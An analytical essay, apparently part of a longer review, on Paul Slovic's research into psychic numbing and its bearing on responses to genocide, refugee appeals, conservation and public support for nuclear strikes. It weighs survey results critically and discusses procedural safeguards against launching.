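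In 2015 Slovic applied the idea to genocide. Leaders may sincerely believe that endangered people deserve protection, yet put national security first when they have to choose between the two. In this account, numbing makes distant deaths easy to overlook, so leaders focus on the more immediate physical, financial and political burdens of a rescue. This could explain inaction even if compassion doesn't fall as the toll rises, as long as compassion carries less weight in leaders' decisions than in their speeches.

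Powell's statement on Darfur fits the prominence effect, but it would also fit an administration that cared little about Darfur and wanted to look concerned. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask officials how much security they would give up to save a given number of lives, then check whether their choices matched their answers. If the officials had answered honestly, a consistent mismatch would point to the prominence effect.

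### Laws that would compel action

The UN adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the United States took 40 years to ratify a weakened version. Senator William Proxmire made 3,211 speeches in favour of ratification. In 2007 Slovic called for laws and institutions that would compel a response, and in 2013 he and four co-authors set out what these might look like:

- The Security Council could authorise force in advance for atrocities above a certain scale, while keeping the power to overrule an intervention afterwards.
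- A UN investigation could begin automatically at 10 deaths, and the investigators could gain further powers at 100. The numbers are only illustrations.
- National laws could automatically impose sanctions or increase foreign aid.
- Regional bodies such as the African Union could have more freedom to use force without the Council's approval.
- Governments could have to publish a plan weighing the costs and benefits of possible responses to a genocide, and regularly justify any failure to act.

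Automatic triggers would help against both numbing and the prominence effect, because governments would commit themselves before a particular crisis made the drawbacks of acting vivid. But the states now blocking action would have to agree to them. Slovic and colleagues reply that numbing may hide a real preference for stopping genocide, so reform might help states do what they already want. This reply works only if psychology is a large part of why states fail to act. States that stay out because of their interests would probably reject binding rules or evade them.

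Governments might more readily accept a duty to deliberate, since it leaves the final decision to them. Slovic and colleagues compare it to the environmental impact statements that many countries require before government projects. But deliberation does not reliably increase concern. In another experiment by Small and colleagues, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had answered questions about their feelings, while gifts to the statistical victims did not differ. Having to justify a decision could even strengthen the prominence effect, because putting security first is easy to justify. The design of the report would therefore matter. If it had to show the number of lives each option would save beside the cost, officials would face a choice more like the one in which most of Kogut and Ritov's participants favoured the seven children over the one.

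## Numbers and Nerves, climate change and nuclear weapons

Slovic has proposed laws that would make governments respond to genocide even when the public feels little. He has also looked for ways to help people feel more when they read large numbers. He and his son Scott, a professor of literature and the environment, edited *Numbers and Nerves* (2015), a collection of essays and interviews about how numbers quickly numb readers, even though nobody can fully describe a genocide or a warming climate without them.

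### Joining numbers to stories

The book opens with psychological chapters on genocide and pseudoinefficacy. Its other contributors include journalists, literary critics, naturalists and activists. Its central idea, according to a summary in Decision Science News, is that people think best when they combine abstract information with experience. The cover photograph is an example. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Numbers and Nerves*, it shows 888,246 red ceramic poppies in the moat of the Tower of London, representing the Commonwealth soldiers who died in the First World War. A visitor could see both a single flower and how far the flowers stretched.

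The two Slovics and a third author run a website, the Arithmetic of Compassion, to make psychic numbing better known. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement of a talk about the site, the Slovics describe written and spoken personal testimony as an especially promising way to communicate a crisis. The site also has posts that apply the research to the news, such as one from 2020 in which Slovic used numbing to explain the American government's response to Covid-19.

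People gave less to Rokia when the donation letter about her also included statistics, so numbers can weaken the effect of a story. The combined letter still raised slightly more than the statistics alone, so adding a story to statistics might increase donations, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The response to a photograph of a drowned Syrian boy showed how strongly a single image can affect people, and for how long. On 2 September 2015, pictures of Alan Kurdi lying face down on a Turkish beach spread around the world. By a conservative estimate, the war in Syria had already killed about 250,000 people. In 2017 Slovic and his colleagues published an analysis of donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees that had opened a month before the photograph appeared.

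Average daily giving rose about 56-fold, from 34,284 kronor in the week before the photograph to 1,908,437 in the week after. It fell to 404,626 in the second week. By the sixth week it was 57,990, no longer reliably higher than before the photograph, although just as many Syrians were still seeking asylum in Sweden.

Regular giving held up better. The number of people signing up for monthly donations rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none had cancelled by January. The published cancellation rate of 0.02% would be less than one person, so it is probably a misprint for 2%. This suggests that a charity can keep receiving donations after people's feelings fade if it asks for a lasting commitment while they still have those feelings.

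The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the photograph's effect from that of the other refugee news in those weeks. It also compared an image with statistics that had already failed to move people, so it did not test the book's proposal to combine the two. Slovic and his colleagues recommended that governments use such periods of attention to improve how they make decisions. They suggested tools such as a table with a column for each possible intervention and a row for each value at stake, such as civilian lives, cost and national security.

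### Polar bears, sea turtles and the climate

Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) made a similar argument in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, proposing that compassion fade could weaken people's willingness to confront environmental problems, including climate change. They tested whether it also occurs when the victims are animals. State of the Planet (2013), a Columbia University news site, illustrated the question by asking whether a passer-by would give more to save the entire Arctic population of polar bears or to help one struggling bear.

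Markowitz and colleagues found compassion fade for animals, but only among people who were not environmentalists. They saw this as a barrier to broad public support, since a campaign has to win over people who are not already committed. The difference also casts doubt on the idea that compassion fades because of a general limit on how much people can feel, since environmentalists should share that limit. Perhaps environmentalists are used to caring about populations and species, so they respond to a group as a single thing worth saving.

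Later results are mixed. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors* (2022), 60 people watched a virtual-reality appeal about sea turtles. They gave an average of $2.90 when it showed one turtle and $1.86 when it showed seven (p = .03). But the researchers compared six measures, and this difference would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals about one human victim and many. It also cites an earlier experiment by P. Sol Hart, in which a story about many polar bears produced more support for climate policy than a story about one.

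Hart's result matters more for climate change than the donation results do, because cutting emissions depends largely on public policy. None of these experiments tested whether people care too little about the many humans a warmer climate would harm.

### The growth of the war plans

In Slovic's work on nuclear war, numbing affects people deciding whether to kill, rather than whether to help. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, start with the laws of war, which forbid attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian deaths in relation to the military advantage. These laws set no numerical limit, so planners must judge what is excessive. If one enormous death toll feels much like another, they may approve an attack they would otherwise reject.

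Slovic and Lin take an example from the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg. The number of deaths planners expected if the United States carried out its nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Ellsberg, the number rose because planners had replaced atomic bombs with far more powerful hydrogen bombs while aiming at essentially the same, ever-growing set of targets, not because anyone had newly judged the increase necessary.

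If the exponent of 0.32 from the study of the perceived size of wars applies here, 200 million deaths would feel only about 2.3 times as bad as 15 million. Numbing may therefore have made the increase easier to accept. But Ellsberg's account also fits a simpler explanation, that the extra deaths were a by-product of new equipment and nobody had to weigh them.

Slovic and Lin also use the example of General Curtis LeMay, who directed the firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War and later said, "Killing Japanese didn't bother me." This sounds like indifference to the enemy's deaths from the first one, rather than a loss of feeling as they multiplied. Slovic and Lin themselves give a large role to hatred and dehumanisation.

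### The Iran scenario and the wish to punish

In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey based on an imaginary war with Iran. Participants read a mock news story in which Iran had attacked the United States in response to sanctions, and an American invasion had stalled. The United States could fight on and win but lose 20,000 troops, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, its second-largest city. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

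Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that about 56% favoured the strike at the lower civilian death toll and 48% at the higher. About 59% said they would support a president who had decided to strike, at either toll. Slovic regards the second result as psychic numbing. The first suggests that the toll mattered somewhat when people made the choice themselves.

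Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, gave the same story to 444 Americans. Approval of the strike was 34.5% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 33.9% when it would kill 2 million. They took this as further evidence of numbing, but each group had only about 220 people, so the survey could easily have missed a drop of eight percentage points. Overall approval was well below 59%, perhaps because the new answer scale made people say explicitly that they approved, or because Democrats were reluctant to back a strike by President Trump.

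The survey's clearest finding was that approval of the strike was linked to four other views: favouring the death penalty, supporting immigration raids, supporting a strict abortion law, and putting gun rights before gun control. Fewer than 10% of people who held none of these views approved of the strike, compared with 66% of those who held all four. The researchers called the number of these views a person held a punishment index. They accepted that opponents of abortion might object to the label, and said that the main results did not depend on the abortion question.

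Approval was also higher among people who felt distant from Iranians or rated them as less than fully human. Many supporters thought the strike was ethical and blamed Iran's leaders for the civilian deaths. Slovic and colleagues connect these attitudes through "virtuous violence", Alan Fiske and Tage Rai's term for harm people inflict because they believe it is morally right.

These attitudes could also explain the flat response to civilian deaths. Someone who thinks the victims deserve their fate may not see their deaths as bad at all, in which case killing twenty times as many would make no difference, even to a person who isn't numb to large numbers in general.

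### How many troops would justify a strike?

For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues varied the number of American lives at stake. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults, with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Each person read about one nuclear strike and, in all but one version, one projected number of troop deaths. In most versions the strike would prevent all further troop deaths. The version that did not mention troop deaths described political tension and public opposition to the war instead. The table shows the percentage who preferred the strike to the ground war, based on the counts in the paper's supplement.

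| Projected US troop deaths | Strike killing 100,000 civilians | Strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

At up to 1,000 troop deaths, raising civilian deaths from 100,000 to 2 million had almost no effect on support. It lowered support by 10 percentage points at 20,000 troop deaths and by 14 at 40,000. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that people compared the two tolls as a ratio, since 40,000 is a large share of 100,000 but a tiny share of 2 million. Several respondents explained their choice this way.

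The share of strike supporters who were highly punitive also fell as more troops were put at risk. The researchers used a longer, eight-question punishment index and called people highly punitive if they endorsed at least five of the views. When 100 troops were at risk, 32 of the 43 supporters of the smaller strike were highly punitive. When 40,000 were at risk, 41 of the 99 supporters were. The supporters at low troop losses may mostly have wanted to punish Iran, while many of the additional supporters at higher losses may have been weighing American lives against Iranian ones. If so, punitiveness explains more of the flat response at low losses than numbing does.

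Diminishing sensitivity can narrow the felt difference between 100,000 civilian deaths and 100 troop deaths, but it can't make a strike attractive by itself. It applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and on a curve that always rises, the larger toll still feels worse. With an exponent of 0.32, 100,000 civilian deaths would feel about nine times as bad as 100 troop deaths, instead of a thousand times. Someone who gave American deaths ten times the weight of Iranian ones would then prefer the bomb. Slovic and his colleagues therefore combine numbing with loyalty to one's own side.

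The study also included a test like the refugee-camp experiments of 1997. In two extra groups, the bomb would reduce troop deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, which saves as many soldiers as reducing deaths from 8,000 to zero. With the same exponent, and measuring losses from zero deaths, saving all 8,000 should matter about five times as much as saving 8,000 out of 20,000.

The supplement gives a 97.5% probability that support for the smaller strike was higher when it would save all 8,000. The probability was 85% for the larger strike and 98.1% for the two together. So people probably valued saving the same number of soldiers less when more were in danger. But saving all 8,000 solves the whole problem, and Slovic believes that reaching zero deaths has a special appeal. In the other version, 12,000 Americans would die even after a nuclear strike, which may have made it seem ineffective. The test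 can't distinguish a flattening curve from a preference for complete solutions.

### A smaller bomb beside a larger one

Later in the survey, everyone chose again between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, while support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%. Of those who had initially preferred the ground war, 169 switched to the smaller strike, and one wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain".

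Among people who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support rose only from 31.6% to 32.2%. The researchers had expected a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another look better. A few people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, but others switched from the smaller strike to the larger one or to the ground war.

Part of the rise to 40.0% can be explained without bias, because some people will accept 100,000 civilian deaths but not 2 million, and the option of a less deadly strike lets them act on that view. But both groups now had the same three options, and the people who had started with the larger strike were still about eight percentage points more willing to use a nuclear weapon. The most likely reason is contrast, since 100,000 deaths may seem moderate to someone who has just been thinking about 2 million.

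Joint evaluation is therefore an uncertain cure for numbing. Comparing the strikes made people much more sensitive to the number of deaths, and very few still chose to kill 2 million. But it also made killing 100,000 civilians seem acceptable to many people.

People still chose the ground war about 70% of the time. More than four in five of those who chose it both times said the principle of never using nuclear weapons was moderately or very important to their decision. Many others thought it wrong to kill civilians to protect soldiers, who had accepted the risks of combat.

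The respondents were also members of the public answering an online survey for a modest payment. They could not choose to negotiate, and they knew that nobody would die. A president would have advisers and would have to consider retaliation and the reaction of other countries. American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, despite heavy troop losses. Slovic and his colleagues reply that this restraint depended partly on vivid memories of Hiroshima and fear of escalation, and they think both have faded. They may be right that leaders are open to the same influences, but these surveys can't show how likely a leader is to order a strike.

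### An option not to launch

If the options presented to a president shape the decision, changing them should help. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" alongside the strikes, on the same page and in the same format. The political scientist Sharon Weiner has tested part of this idea in a survey. According to Scientific American, more respondents decided against launching when the survey listed that option than when it listed only strikes with different death tolls. A president can always refuse to launch, but Weiner's result suggests that some people don't think of refusing unless reminded.

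Slovic and his co-authors also want "friction", meaning checklists and independent challenges that slow the decision. Slovic and Lin would gain time by removing the need to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. They also suggest requiring a second official, such as the secretary of defense, to agree to a launch, and having an adviser describe the likely human consequences.

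In 1981, the negotiation expert Roger Fisher made a more drastic proposal, which was to implant the launch code near a volunteer's heart so that the president would have to kill one person before killing millions. According to Slovic and Lin, some people objected that this would distort the president's judgement. The objection illustrates the problem Slovic describes, since it implies that one visible death is a greater obstacle than millions of distant ones.

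Preparation may also help. In a 1983 exercise called Proud Prophet, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff simulated a conflict using real war plans, and it ended in a global nuclear exchange. Slovic and Lin report that the administration's nuclear rhetoric became much less aggressive afterward. A single exercise can't prove that the simulation caused the change, but the participants were actual decision makers.

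Delay has weaker support than the explicit option not to launch. More time helps only if leaders use it to consider the civilians, and many people in the 2024 survey moved towards a strike when they chose again. Vivid information could make leaders more or less willing to strike, because the deaths of American soldiers can be as vivid as those of foreign civilians. Requiring a second official's consent could weaken deterrence by making retaliation less certain.

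Slovic and colleagues also warn that AI-enabled deception could outpace officials' ability to verify information in a crisis. They conclude that if nuclear weapons remain, somebody will eventually use them, so safer procedures should be steps towards abolition. The prediction of eventual use holds if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. At an illustrative 1% a year, the chance of a century without nuclear use would be about 37%, and it would keep shrinking after that. Surveys of the public can't measure the real risk.
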